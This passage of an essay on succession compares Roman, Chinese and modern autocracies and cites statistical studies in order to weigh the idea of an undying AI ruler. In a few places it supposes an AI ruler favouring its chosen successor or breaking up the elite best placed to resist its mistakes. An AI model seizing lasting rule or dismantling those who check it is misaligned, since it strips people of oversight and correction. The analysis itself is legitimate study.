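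The conspirators gave power to Pertinax, an elderly general and senator. The Praetorians murdered him within three months and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who outbid his rival. Armies on the Danube and in Syria proclaimed their own emperors, Septimius Severus and Pescennius Niger. Severus took Rome that summer and defeated Niger in 194. In 197 he defeated Clodius Albinus, the governor of Britain, whom he had earlier placated with the rank of Caesar.

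Nerva and Pertinax each came to power in old age after a palace murder, and each soon faced a hostile guard. Nerva survived by adopting Trajan, a general with legions, in 97. Pertinax had no such ally. He had a son, but Börm cites a report in the *Historia Augusta* that he would not make the boy Caesar until the boy had earned it. This was scrupulous, but it gave no army a reason to protect Pertinax. The comparison suggests that Trajan's adoption worked at least partly because it was a military alliance, whatever his merits.

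### Was adoption a principle?

The best-known statement of the principle is a speech in *The Principle of Adoption*, an extract from Tacitus's *Histories*. Tacitus gives it to the old emperor Galba, who adopted a young nobleman named Piso in January 69. Galba says that being born to a ruling family is an accident, whereas someone who adopts can use his judgement. Augustus had looked for a successor within his own family, but Galba had looked in the whole state, and he offered this choice as a substitute for freedom. The Praetorians killed Galba and Piso five days after the adoption. David Shotter thinks that Tacitus most likely composed the speech himself. If so, it is better evidence of what a senator thought after Nerva had adopted Trajan than of what Galba believed in 69.

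Pliny the Younger made a similar case in his *Panegyricus*, a speech of thanks delivered before Trajan in 100. He argued that a man who is to rule everyone should be chosen from among everyone. Two notorious emperors, Tiberius and Nero, had also come to power by adoption, but D'Onofrio notes Pliny's answer that their stepfathers had adopted them to please a wife. Yet Pliny did not ask Trajan to prefer a stranger to his own child. Near the end of the speech, he prayed that Trajan might have a son to succeed him, and hoped that the son would resemble someone Trajan would have adopted.

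These speeches still make the sensible point that someone who chooses an adult can look at his record, while a father who promotes a child of five is guessing. Pliny also thought that Trajan governed well because he had lived as a subject under Domitian and remembered it, an experience Commodus never had. These advantages would be real even if emperors adopted heirs because they had no sons.

The emperors do seem to have adopted heirs because they lacked sons to succeed them. Börm notes that almost every emperor with a natural son tried to make him his successor, and D'Onofrio calls the age of adopted emperors a product of practical and political necessity. The emperors also tied their adopted heirs to the family by marriage. Marcus married Antoninus's daughter, which made Commodus a grandson of Antoninus by blood, and Verus married a daughter of Marcus. These marriages would be hard to explain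 if Romans had thought birth irrelevant. An AI that helps to make its own successor could show a similar partiality.

Emperors without sons did not always choose relatives, however. Nerva passed over his relatives for Trajan, and Hadrian passed over Fuscus, his sister's grandson, before Fuscus was killed. Hadrian and Marcus had family ties to the men who adopted them, while Trajan, Antoninus and Verus had no close ties to theirs. Childless emperors had some freedom of choice, and on several occasions they used it well. But none of these emperors disinherited a living son in favour of a better man, which would have shown a commitment to adoption as a principle.

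### Could Marcus have passed over Commodus?

Marcus would have been the first of these emperors to pass over a son. Börm argues that an emperor could hardly do this without bloodshed, because the son was heir to his father's property and followers even if he held no office. The only emperor's son Börm knows to have been excluded without violence is Britannicus, whose father Claudius promoted his stepson Nero instead. Britannicus died a few months into Nero's reign, and ancient writers said that Nero had poisoned him, so his exclusion probably only delayed the bloodshed.

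Olivier Hekster's 2002 study of Commodus supports this view of the family's importance. Many historians hold that an emperor ruled only as long as the army, senate and people accepted him, and Börm reports Hekster's argument that this did not make dynasty unimportant. Soldiers could refuse an emperor's son, but they had strong reasons to want one. Cassius Dio writes that when Marcus died, Salvius Julianus commanded a large and devoted army and could have done whatever he liked against Commodus. He did nothing, partly out of goodwill towards Marcus, and Commodus later had him killed. If loyalty to Marcus could protect Commodus even from such a general, a rival emperor would have had to overcome it.

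Marcus had an alternative to disinheriting his son. His son-in-law Claudius Pompeianus was an experienced general, and Marcus could have made him senior emperor with Commodus as his heir, much as Hadrian had put Antoninus ahead of the young Marcus. That would have delayed Commodus's sole rule and given him longer to learn. But Hadrian's arrangement had depended on Marcus waiting patiently for twenty-three years, and on nobody using him against Antoninus. Commodus would have been a grown man, the son of a famous emperor, and resentful at being passed over, so Pompeianus would have had good reason to fear him.

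So Marcus probably could not have excluded Commodus without killing him or risking a civil war, but that doesn't make his decision right. Civil war came anyway, after thirteen years of misrule. An earlier war might have done less harm, or it might have done more, since Rome was still fighting on the Danube in 180. Dio thought Marcus had foreseen his son's weakness, but he offered this as his own opinion and wrote it knowing how the reign had ended.

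### Good and bad emperors, according to senators

The judgments of these emperors come mostly from senators, or from writers who shared their outlook, and they rest largely on how each emperor treated senators. Cassius Dio praises Nerva and Trajan for swearing not to kill senators and keeping their word. He excuses Trajan's drinking and love of war. He calls Hadrian's rule extremely mild, but says that people hated him for the executions at its beginning and end, and that the senate long resisted giving him the usual honours after death.

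Yet Cassius Dio also reports that after the Jewish revolt in Judaea, Hadrian's generals killed 580,000 people in raids and battles and destroyed 985 villages. He adds that famine, disease and fire killed more people than anyone could count. The figures may be inflated, but Dio describes nothing close to this scale under Commodus. A historian from Judaea would be very unlikely to count Hadrian among the good emperors.

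Commodus may have looked better to people outside the senate. He gave generous cash handouts, and the crowd that wanted Cleander dead blessed the emperor. Hekster has argued that Commodus dressed as Hercules to appeal to the people and the soldiers, not simply because he was mad. Severus, who needed a link to the old dynasty, declared himself a son of Marcus and had the senate make Commodus a god. Later writers returned to the hostile verdict. Eutropius, writing in the fourth century, says that people judged Commodus an enemy of the human race even after his death.

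Commodus also fitted Dio's pattern of decline. Dio wrote that with Marcus's death Rome passed from a kingdom of gold to one of iron and rust, and Noe, in *The 'Age of Iron and Rust' in Cassius Dio's Roman History*, traces Stoic ideas in Dio's judgment of political decline. Still, Dio's bias does not clear Commodus. Dio says that Commodus gathered men who had lost their feet, dressed them as giants and clubbed them to death. If he did, he was a bad ruler by anyone's standard. The sale of offices and the failure to govern are also harder to dismiss as snobbery, because they harmed people well beyond the senate.

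The good reigns are less well documented than their reputation suggests. Dio's account of Antoninus, who reigned longest of the five, is almost entirely lost, and the *Historia Augusta* is a weak substitute.

### How much five emperors can prove

The successions from 96 to 180 cannot show that adopting an heir works better than passing power to a son by birth. Of the five good emperors, Nerva did not come to power by adoption, and the other four came from only three decisions: Nerva's choice of Trajan, the disputed choice of Hadrian, and Hadrian's single arrangement for both Antoninus and Marcus. If each decision independently had an even chance of turning out well, all three would still do so one time in eight. Historians also picked out this period because it went well. Adoption looks much less reliable when Tiberius, Nero and Piso are included, and Commodus is only one case of succession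 by birth.

The reigns from Nerva to Commodus support the succession objection, because one clear failure is enough to show that a good successor is never guaranteed. It is hard to imagine a ruler better placed to secure one than Marcus Aurelius, who was conscientious and widely admired and had years to prepare, yet his son Commodus ruled badly. Even after eighty-four years of mostly capable government, no office or assembly could restrain Commodus. An undying Marcus would have spared Rome from him, provided that Marcus stayed as he was. Instead, Marcus died at fifty-eight and left power to an eighteen-year-old who might have ruled for another forty years. Commodus was eventually murdered, but murder removed good emperors as well as bad ones, since the Praetorians killed the much better Pertinax less than three months later.

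## The bad emperor problem in China

Chinese governments worked on the problem of bad emperors for two thousand years, far more deliberately than Rome did. In his 2012 essay for The American Interest, Fukuyama argued that they never developed courts that could limit the ruler or a way for subjects to hold him accountable. They relied instead on a bureaucracy that followed rules and customs, and on a Confucian education that taught rulers to put the public interest first. Terrible emperors still came to power occasionally, he wrote, citing Empress Wu of the Tang dynasty, the Wanli Emperor of the Ming, and Mao.

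The problem came up again in 2018, when Xi Jinping moved to abolish the term limits on China's presidency. In *China's 'bad emperor' returns*, Fukuyama repeated the argument, citing Wu and Mao but not Wanli. He added that no individual is ever wise or benevolent enough to rule indefinitely, a claim that also counts against an undying ruler. He also thought regular turnover brings in new ideas and lets a new generation hold earlier leaders to account, which would be a reason to replace even a good ruler.

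### Were Wu and Wanli bad emperors?

Wu Zetian was the only woman to rule China as emperor in her own name. She entered the palace as a junior concubine, became empress in 655, governed for her ailing husband and then through two of her sons, and took the throne herself in 690. A palace coup removed her in 705, when she was about eighty.

Fukuyama charges that Empress Wu killed off much of the Tang aristocracy. She did have many princes and officials killed, but the aristocracy outlived her by more than 150 years. Wang (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, a summary of his book on the subject, dates its destruction to a rebellion led by the salt merchant Huang Chao in the late ninth century. Tackett (2024), in a critical review of that book, also titled *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, accepts this part of the account, which follows his own research.

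The evidence on Wu's character is poor. The China Project's *Wu Zetian, the most controversial woman in Chinese history* (2020) quotes an accusation that she murdered her sister, brothers, ruler and mother. The accusation comes from a manifesto that the poet Luo Binwang wrote in 684 for a rebellion against her. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Demonization of Empress Wu* points out that court historians wrote to instruct future rulers and disliked both usurpers and women in power. Some other accounts came from relatives who loathed her, and Wu tampered with the record herself. *The Villainous Image of Wu Zetian* notes that people of her own century recognised the prosperity of her reign. None of this shows that she was innocent of the killings. She was probably ruthless but competent, which makes her a weak example of an emperor who plunged the country into chaos.

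Critics fault the Wanli Emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, for neglect. Fukuyama says that Wanli, in a fit of pique, refused to leave his palace or sign documents for nearly a decade. Wanli wanted to make his third son heir, his officials insisted on the eldest, and they fought about it for more than fifteen years before he gave way in 1601. He also stopped holding audiences and left many posts vacant.

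Wanli's officials shared the blame for his neglect. According to the encyclopedia article *Wanli Emperor*, they discouraged him from travelling, riding and practising archery because they feared he would turn out like a wayward predecessor. The historian Ray Huang thought the bureaucracy may even have needed a disengaged figurehead by this time, according to Samurai Archives' *Wanli Emperor*. Wanli did not neglect everything. His armies put down a serious rebellion in the southwest and helped Korea repel two Japanese invasions, and some Chinese historians are reassessing him.

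ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, an interview with Yasheng Huang of MIT, describes a much freer emperor. Huang argues that Wanli met opposition only over the heir, and that nobody considered overthrowing him when he stopped ruling. Both accounts fit a system in which officials could obstruct an emperor but could not make him work. They could replace an emperor in an emergency, but had no such remedy for one who stayed in his palace and did nothing. In 1449, after Mongols captured the reigning emperor, his ministers and the empress dowager enthroned his half-brother.

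### Teaching and correcting the ruler

Confucian officials put great trust in education, but Wanli's good behaviour under a strict tutor was a poor guide to what he would do without one. He became emperor as a child, and his chief minister, Zhang Juzheng, strictly supervised his lessons and phased out calligraphy as a distraction. A biography from EBSCO describes the young emperor as intelligent, concerned for the people and willing to hold regular audiences. After Zhang died in 1582, Wanli stripped him of his honours and confiscated his family's property, and he later cancelled his own evening lessons.

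In 1084 the official Sima Guang completed a 294-volume history of China, which his emperor had commissioned so that later rulers could learn from earlier ones' mistakes. Wang reports in *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?* that Mao kept a copy by his bed and claimed to have read it seventeen times. Wang thinks it appealed to Mao because he, like the emperors, had to work out how to stay in power. A ruler could learn from the book which methods had worked, but not which goals to pursue.

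Fear of historians' verdict could also restrain a ruler. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* compares this verdict to the Last Judgment and suggests that many emperors cared about it. Scholars normally wrote a dynasty's official history under the next dynasty, when they had no reason to fear the emperors they were judging. But an undying ruler would always be there to supervise the historians.

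Officials had a duty to tell a living emperor when he was wrong, and some held posts created for that purpose. This worked when the emperor was willing to listen. Taizong, the second Tang emperor, put up with years of blunt criticism from his minister Wei Zheng, and when Wei died, Taizong said he had lost a mirror. In 1566, Wanli's grandfather, the Jiajing Emperor, jailed the official Hai Rui for a critical memorial, and Hai Rui went free only because the emperor died.

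Yasheng Huang told ChinaTalk that in earlier periods emperors often executed ministers who disagreed with them, while under the civil service examinations such ministers typically resigned. He thinks the later ministers accepted the system's legitimacy and so posed less of a threat. Resignation spared critics' lives, but it still removed them from office and left the policy in place. Huang and Clair Yang found that candidates from wealthy families did worse in the final examination, where the emperor presided and knew who they were. They suspect that emperors were avoiding officials with power of their own. If so, the officials responsible for correcting the emperor were the ones who depended on him most.

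The chancellor's office gave officials more influence. According to Wang (2019), in *China's State Development in Comparative Historical Perspective*, the chief councillor under the Tang was almost the emperor's equal because a close-knit aristocracy supported the office. The founder of the Ming executed his chancellor for treason in 1380 and abolished the post, which Wang treats as a late step in a concentration of power that had begun under the Song. The founder worked hard enough to direct the ministries himself, but many of his descendants did not. The grand secretaries and eunuchs who did the work for them had authority only as long as the emperor favoured them.

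### Naming the heir in secret

The Qing dynasty answered the crown prince problem by keeping the emperor's choice of heir secret. The Kangxi Emperor had named a son as heir in infancy, deposed him, restored him and deposed him again, while the other sons formed factions. The son who succeeded in 1722, the Yongzheng Emperor, faced rumours that he had stolen the throne. He wrote his choice of heir on paper, sealed it in a box behind a tablet high in a palace hall, and kept a second copy for comparison. Nobody knew which prince to flatter or kill, and the emperor could change his mind without a public quarrel. The secrecy also gave each prince a reason to behave well while his father lived.

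The method produced four peaceful accessions between 1735 and 1850, but it could not improve the available sons or restrain whichever one was chosen. It also needed several sons to choose from, and in 1861 the Xianfeng Emperor died leaving only one, aged five.

Most dynasties named an heir openly, if at all. Of the 282 emperors Wang studied, 130 designated a crown prince, and they were 64% less likely to be deposed than the others. Wang borrows the economist Gordon Tullock's explanation that once officials know the heir, they plan for a future under him and have less to gain from a coup. The heir may be tempted to kill the ruler, but a son can usually wait. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) also finds that rulers who appointed a successor were less likely to die violently. Neither finding proves that naming an heir made emperors safer. Some emperors who named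 no heir had no son, and an emperor whose court was already plotting against him may have been unable to name one.

### Good emperors who declined

A good emperor could also turn bad during his reign. Xuanzong of Tang came to the throne in 712 and for more than twenty years governed through a series of able and outspoken chancellors, some of whom had risen under Wu. In 736, when he was about fifty, he dismissed the last of them and left most business to Li Linfu, who discouraged criticism and kept rivals away from court. Xuanzong meanwhile gave the general An Lushan command of three frontier armies. An rebelled in 755 and took both capitals, and the war lasted until 763. The number of people on the tax registers fell by about two thirds, largely because the government lost track of them, but huge numbers also died.

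The Qianlong Emperor, whom Yongzheng had named in the sealed box, reigned from 1735 and extended the empire far into Central Asia. From the late 1770s he gave more and more power to Heshen, a favourite who took bribes on a vast scale. Qianlong abdicated in 1796, so as not to reign longer than his grandfather Kangxi, but kept control until he died in 1799 at eighty-seven. Within days his son, the Jiaqing Emperor, arrested Heshen and forced him to kill himself. In this case succession ended the abuse, because nobody could remove Heshen while Qianlong lived.

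An undying AI would escape part of this pattern, since old age probably contributed to Qianlong's decline. But Xuanzong was middle-aged when he stopped listening, and Wanli was about twenty-five when he stopped leaving Beijing. Success, resentment and a court that controlled what they heard are more likely explanations than age. An AI might never feel resentment, but it would still have to rely on people's reports. If those reports slowly became more flattering, it could govern worse without any change in its aims.

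### Who ruled when the emperor did not

When an emperor was weak or young, other people often ruled in his name. The Tianqi Emperor, Wanli's grandson, took little interest in government, and in the 1620s the eunuch Wei Zhongxian used the emperor's name to purge and torture critics. Wei fell when Tianqi died and a less pliable brother succeeded him. In 1861 the Empress Dowager Cixi overthrew the eight ministers whom the Xianfeng Emperor had appointed as regents for his young son. She dominated the government through that son and then through a nephew, whom she confined to the palace after he backed radical reforms in 1898. Such rule was not always bad. Zhang Juzheng, who governed for the young Wanli, raised state revenues and made the administration more efficient.

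Chen and Lin find that rulers who began under a regency of ministers were more likely to die violently. *Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025) reports that female regents, by contrast, made young emperors' reigns more stable. It attributes this to custom, which protected these women from purges but also discouraged them from taking the throne, so neither side had to strike first. Wu, who did take the throne, is the major exception. A regent who kept the dynasty stable could also hold its emperor captive, as Cixi did.

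Huang Zongxi, whose father was one of Wei Zhongxian's victims, became the system's sharpest critic. In *Waiting for the Dawn*, written in the early 1660s after the Ming had collapsed, he argued that the first princes had worked for everyone's benefit, while later ones treated the country as family property to hand down to their sons. The philosopher Xunzi had taught in the third century BC that good government comes from good men and not from laws. Huang argued that good laws have to come first, because bad laws constrain even a good ruler. By good laws he meant those that served everyone, and he denied that a ruler's command was enough to make a law good.

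Huang also explained how the chancellor's office had protected the state from bad heirs. The throne passed from father to son but the chancellorship did not, so a capable chancellor could make up for an unworthy emperor. Huang thought Ming misrule began when the dynasty's founder abolished the post. He wanted to restore it, and to have the emperor sit among the students at the imperial college while its head criticised his policies. *The Chinese Philosopher All Libertarians Should Know* stresses that Huang made the people masters and the state their tenant, though he did not want to abolish the emperorship. But he gave nobody the power to remove an emperor who ignored the chancellor and the college. Under the Qing his book circulated mostly in private, until reformers reprinted it in the 1890s.

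### The sovereign's dilemma

Wang finds nearly the opposite in China of what Olson's theory predicts, which is that long reigns help a country because a ruler who expects to stay will invest in it. In the late Tang, elites toppled five of twelve emperors, yet the empire was rich and powerful. From the Song dynasty onward emperors became much safer, and by the eighteenth century the average reign was almost twenty years. Over the same centuries, taxes fell from more than 15% of the economy in the early Song to about 1% under the Qing.

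Wang calls his explanation the sovereign's dilemma. An elite that can act together can build a strong state, but it can also overthrow the ruler, so the ruler divides it to stay in power. The Song emperor Shenzong, for example, backed ambitious tax and army reforms from 1069 but kept their opponents in office, on the advice of a minister who thought quarrelling officials would not dare to do wrong. The quarrels protected Shenzong but severely weakened the reforms, and the opponents abolished what was left of them after he died in 1085.

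In his 2019 essay, Wang explains why a divided elite would oppose taxes. Families can buy protection from the state by paying taxes, or provide their own through clans and militias. The state can protect one more district at little extra cost, so a family with relatives all over the empire does better with a national army, while a family whose relatives all live in one county can defend them more cheaply itself. Wang argues that after Huang Chao's rebels destroyed the aristocracy, the examinations filled the government with men from these local families.

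Tackett, a historian of the Tang, finds the idea useful but disputes much of the evidence. He checked a sample of Wang's data and found relatives of Tang officials listed in their clans' ancestral counties, which the great families had left by the end of the seventh century. He therefore sees a tight marriage network around the capitals in that period, not a nationwide one. He also says most historians of late imperial China now reject the premise that the state grew weaker after the Song. The Qing conquered one of the largest land empires in history while collecting those low taxes. Tackett suggests that local elites who took over defence and welfare may have helped the state survive on less money, much as provinces do in a federation.

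The link between long reigns and low taxes may have other causes. Ma (2011), in *Rock, Scissors, Paper*, argues that a monopoly ruler with a long time horizon and a very large empire could arrive at low taxes and a stable dynasty. Low taxes would then come from the ruler's security and would not require a deliberate attack on the elite. It is also uncertain whether reigns lengthened. An unsigned comparison, *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, calculates from Wang's data that reigns averaged 13.8 years under the Tang and 28.7 under the Qing. But the Qing figure covers very few emperors, two of whom reigned for about sixty years, and the site reports that Chen and Lin's larger sample has no long-run trend.

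Wang has not shown that security makes a ruler's state weak, but the conflict of interest he describes is real and would remain if the ruler stopped ageing. An AI that did its own administration might not need a capable elite, so it could break one up without losing much. This would remove the people best placed to notice and resist its mistakes.

### From Mao to Xi

Mao had three heirs in succession. The first, Liu Shaoqi, died in detention in 1969 after Mao's followers purged him. The second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country, possibly after attempting a coup. The third, Hua Guofeng, succeeded Mao in 1976, but Deng Xiaoping soon sidelined him. In Wang's interpretation, Mao chose a disloyal successor and then an incompetent one. Deng also had difficulty arranging his succession. KIOS's *All the president's men* (2022) recounts how two of his party chiefs,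 Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, lost their posts before the system stabilized.

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. It set no limit for the leader of the party or the chairman of its military commission, who held most of the real power. Under unwritten rules, leaders in those posts retired at roughly fixed ages, served about ten years, and groomed successors well in advance. In 2002 Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao. A journalist quoted by KIOS called this the first orderly transfer since 1949, though Jiang kept the military post for two more years.

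Fukuyama had doubted in 2012 that these rules would hold. In The American Interest he called the system's apparent institutionalisation largely a mirage, because outsiders had to infer the rules from the party's behaviour, no court could enforce them, and a sufficiently powerful leader could overturn any of them. He thought the rules depended on officials who remembered the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. He asked one such official how younger people would learn the lesson while the party still promoted Mao's memory, and the official had no answer. Machiavelli had made the same point about aristocrats whose fathers had known a tyrant. An undying ruler could at least remember its own country's disasters, provided nobody altered its memory.

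In March 2018 China's national legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the presidential term limit, which proved Fukuyama's doubts correct. In his 2018 essay, he still gave the old rules more credit than he had in 2012, noting that the limits had taken effect three times. He contrasted China with Colombia, where the constitutional court stopped a popular president, Álvaro Uribe, from seeking a third term.

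Xi now faces the same choice as the emperors. According to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), he still had no visible successor when a Central Committee meeting ended on 29 October 2026, a year before the party congress likely to give him a fourth term. He will be 74 by then. Purges have reduced the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, one of them Xi. Researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute argue that naming an heir would give power to a subordinate Xi could not fully control. Deccan Herald's *China Leadership* adds that Xi has called the choice of Mikhail Gorbachev the Soviet Union's fatal mistake, so he presumably also fears an heir who would undo his work.

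In the Harvard Fairbank Center interview *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, Wang himself compared Xi to the emperors he studies. He argued that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has broken the networks among officials, who no longer trust one another and avoid new projects that might expose them to accusations. Xi has acknowledged part of the problem, complaining in a speech published in October 2026 that officials apply some directives wrongly or not at all. Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* reports that the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen thinks an agreed heir is unlikely to emerge before the 2027 congress. But Deng sees a pool of candidates forming as Xi moves officials born in the 1970s into provincial governorships. They would be in their sixties if Xi stayed in power until the mid-2030s.

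## Statistical studies of rulers' deaths, successions and reigns

Commodus and Wanli are famous partly because their reigns went badly, so their cases can't show how often a handover fails or how much difference one ruler usually makes. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure both using data on hundreds of rulers. The futurist Anders Sandberg has also used such data to estimate how much longer dictators would stay in power if they did not age.

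### How much difference a ruler makes

Succession would hardly matter if a country's fortunes depended only on geography, trade and institutions. It is hard to test whether leaders make a difference, because countries often change leaders in response to the economy. A recession may bring down a government, and growth may then recover whatever the next one does. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy.

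They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and found 57 such deaths with enough data on growth before and after. For each death, they compared average growth in income per person in the five years before with that in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they tested whether it changed more after these deaths than chance would explain.

Let σ² be the ordinary yearly variance of growth, *T* the number of years in each period, and θ the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The variance of the change in growth across a death is then

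2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ).

If leaders make no difference, θ is zero and only the first term remains. Jones and Olken observed a variance 31% larger than that term. If σ is 6 percentage points, *T* is five years and ρ is zero, then θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. A decade of that extra growth would make a country roughly 16% richer than it would otherwise have been.

The effect came from autocracies. It was 2.1 points a year for the 29 autocrats in the sample, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders made no detectable difference. It was especially clear for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and undetectable for the fifteen whose countries had them. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and died in a plane crash in 1986. It averaged 2.4% afterwards, as his successor made peace with insurgents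 and turned to free markets.

These samples are small, and the result for all 57 leaders is not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, the probability of seeing changes this large would be 1.7% by one statistical test and 5.7% by the other, just above the usual 5% threshold.

On average, growth barely changed when a leader died, so successors were about as good as the people they replaced. This is hard to reconcile with Machiavelli's account of heirs who decline. But the succession objection starts from a ruler who is better than average. If the quality of a new ruler is unrelated to that of the last, an excellent ruler will usually have an ordinary successor, and so will a terrible one. By Jones and Olken's estimate, the death of an autocrat one standard deviation above average would lower his country's annual growth by about two percentage points, and the death of one equally far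 below average would raise it by as much. An undying ruler would prevent both changes.

Jones and Olken had to infer a leader's quality from growth. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer used a more direct measure for European monarchs between about 1000 and 1800. They used the grades that Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist, gave rulers' intellects in 1913, based on historians' accounts. Of 339 reigns in 13 states, Woods rated the ruler clearly capable in 123, clearly incapable in 128, and neither in 88. Most of these rulers had inherited power, so these ratings suggest a rough failure rate of about 38% for hereditary succession.

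Woods also graded how well each state did, so his opinion of a reign may have affected his opinion of the king. Ottinger and Voigtländer dealt with this by using differences in rulers' ability that came from inbreeding. Royal families had married relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children's mental abilities, and the heir took the throne however able he was. These differences were therefore largely unrelated to how the rulers' countries were doing.

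Carlos II of Spain is the extreme case. His parents were uncle and niece, and earlier marriages between his relatives made him as inbred as a child of siblings. He didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, whose parents were only distantly related, became king in 1759 and was one of the most successful rulers of his time.

Across the whole sample, a ruler one standard deviation more able enlarged his territory by about 16% during his reign, and its urban population by about 14%. The effect disappeared where parliaments or other institutions seriously limited the monarch. In England, for instance, able rulers did better before 1600, but ability made no visible difference afterwards.

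Territory is a poor measure of good government, since one king's gain was often another's loss. Ottinger and Voigtländer find that able rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles, but increased their urban population mostly by acquiring cities rather than by making existing ones grow faster. Woods's grades have a similar limitation because they measure intelligence, so a clever tyrant could score as well as a clever philanthropist. The grades are still more trustworthy than they look, because Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties improved their children, a bias that should have hidden the harm from inbreeding, and because Ottinger and Voigtländer reached similar results using their own grades.

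Both studies support the objection's fifth premise, that a bad ruler with unchecked power does great harm. They also give the defender of benevolent rule a good argument, because checks on power can hold back a good ruler too. Without those checks, it matters more whether the ruler is good or bad. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have stopped Machel's policies but might also have obstructed Deng Xiaoping's in China.

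### Telling good rulers from lucky ones

A state that meant to keep one ruler forever would need to know that the ruler's record reflected the ruler's own merits. Easterly and Pennings have tried to estimate how much individual leaders contribute to economic growth, and they report that many of the leaders with statistically significant effects are surprises. The leaders people praise for a boom often do not stand out once other influences are removed.

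Easterly and Pennings also find that leaders outside democracies are no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect on growth. This result and Jones and Olken's can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction. Growth fluctuates much more in autocracies, so an autocrat needs a larger effect before a statistical test can distinguish it from noise. Jones and Olken looked for a pattern across many leaders' deaths, which is easier to detect than one leader's effect.

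Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali reached a more pessimistic conclusion about autocrats from data on 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They found autocrats with unusually bad growth more often than chance would predict, but not autocrats with unusually good growth. The apparently successful autocrats had mostly inherited growth that was already under way, while growth fell significantly after the bad ones took power. If this is right, an autocrat can more easily ruin an economy than improve one, and unchecked rule is less likely to turn out well than the famous successes suggest.

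People misread those successes partly because they confuse the share of economic miracles that happen under autocrats with the share of autocracies that have one. If five of 100 autocracies and one of 50 democracies have a miracle, five of the six miracles happen under autocrats, although 95% of autocracies never have one.

Growth may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a selfish ruler can want it too. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, tried to separate benevolence from self-interest by looking at other outcomes. Between 1960 and 2019, average growth rates varied nearly twice as much among autocracies as among democracies (standard deviations of 3.4 and 1.8 percentage points), a pattern economists call the autocratic gamble. If benevolent autocrats explained the best results, some autocracies should also stand out for things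 a benevolent ruler would care about, such as schools and healthcare for everyone.

Millemaci and colleagues built an index of long-term benevolence from six indicators. One measures whether public spending benefits everyone or only particular groups, and two measure how equally people receive good education and healthcare. The other three measure whether leaders give reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments when debating major policies. They combined the six using a statistical method that picks out the variation the indicators share, which was about two thirds of the total.

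Democracies scored higher on average in every decade, even after the authors allowed for geography, religion and legal history. Whatever threshold they chose, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies scored above it. In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers. The authors conclude that fast growth under autocrats probably came from the regimes' self-interest, much as Olson's theory would predict, rather than from unusual benevolence.

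The index is somewhat unfair to autocrats. A ruler who built excellent schools but never explained himself in public would lose points on half the indicators. The paper reports that most of its results survive with a smaller set of indicators, which reduces this worry. The index also describes countries over whole decades, so it could miss a good ruler who had a short reign or inherited a dysfunctional state. Even so, it suggests that premise 1, which the objection grants for the sake of argument, has seldom been true of real autocrats. A defender of AI rule can reply that engineers might produce a benevolent ruler more reliably than palace politics does, but history offers little support for that plan.

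### The heir as supporter and rival

Xi Jinping's reluctance to name a successor reflects a dilemma that the political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied in European monarchies. Officials and nobles stay loyal to a ruler partly because they expect future rewards. If an ageing king has no successor, nobody can promise that the rewards will continue after his death, so his supporters have reason to look for another patron. Naming an heir reassures them but creates the crown prince problem, in which the heir may not want to wait for the king to die.

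As Broadstreet explains, Kokkonen and Sundell argue that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, resolves the dilemma because the son can wait for the king to die naturally. He is usually twenty or more years younger than his father and can expect to outlive him, whereas a king's brother may be nearly as old as the king and may never rule if he waits. Under primogeniture, everyone else also knows whom to support when the king dies.

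Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer monarchs lost their thrones to rebels or rivals in states that practised primogeniture than in states with other succession arrangements. The result fits Wang's finding that Chinese emperors with a designated crown prince were safer. But already secure dynasties may have found primogeniture easier to adopt and keep, so the comparison could exaggerate how much the rule helped.

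However, primogeniture does nothing to select an able heir, as Woods's grades show, and it fails when there is no son. Avidit Acharya and Alexander Lee, whose work Broadstreet also summarises, found that European regions whose rulers were more likely to lack male heirs in the Middle Ages are poorer today. They argue that disputed successions led to wars that destroyed institutions. Spain had both problems under Carlos II, who was incapable of governing and whose death without an heir set off a struggle for the throne.

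A ruler whom everyone expected to live forever would escape the dilemma. Its supporters would not have to worry about who would reward them after its death, and it would not have to create a rival to reassure them. But anyone who wanted its power would have to seize it, because they could no longer hope to inherit it. The dilemma would also return as soon as people expected a successor model. Officials would begin to seek favour with whoever was building the new model, and the incumbent would lose influence while still in office.

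A ruler can also become safer by giving up some power. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney found that Christian kings ruled for about as long as Muslim sultans in the eighth century, but later came to rule for much longer. They attribute this to feudalism. European kings needed their nobles to raise armies and had to bargain with them, whereas sultans relied on imported slave soldiers and could ignore local notables. A noble who has secured limits on the king has less to gain from overthrowing him. Religion and geography also differed between the two regions, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that an unchecked ruler may have to rely more on force to stay in power.

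### If dictators did not age

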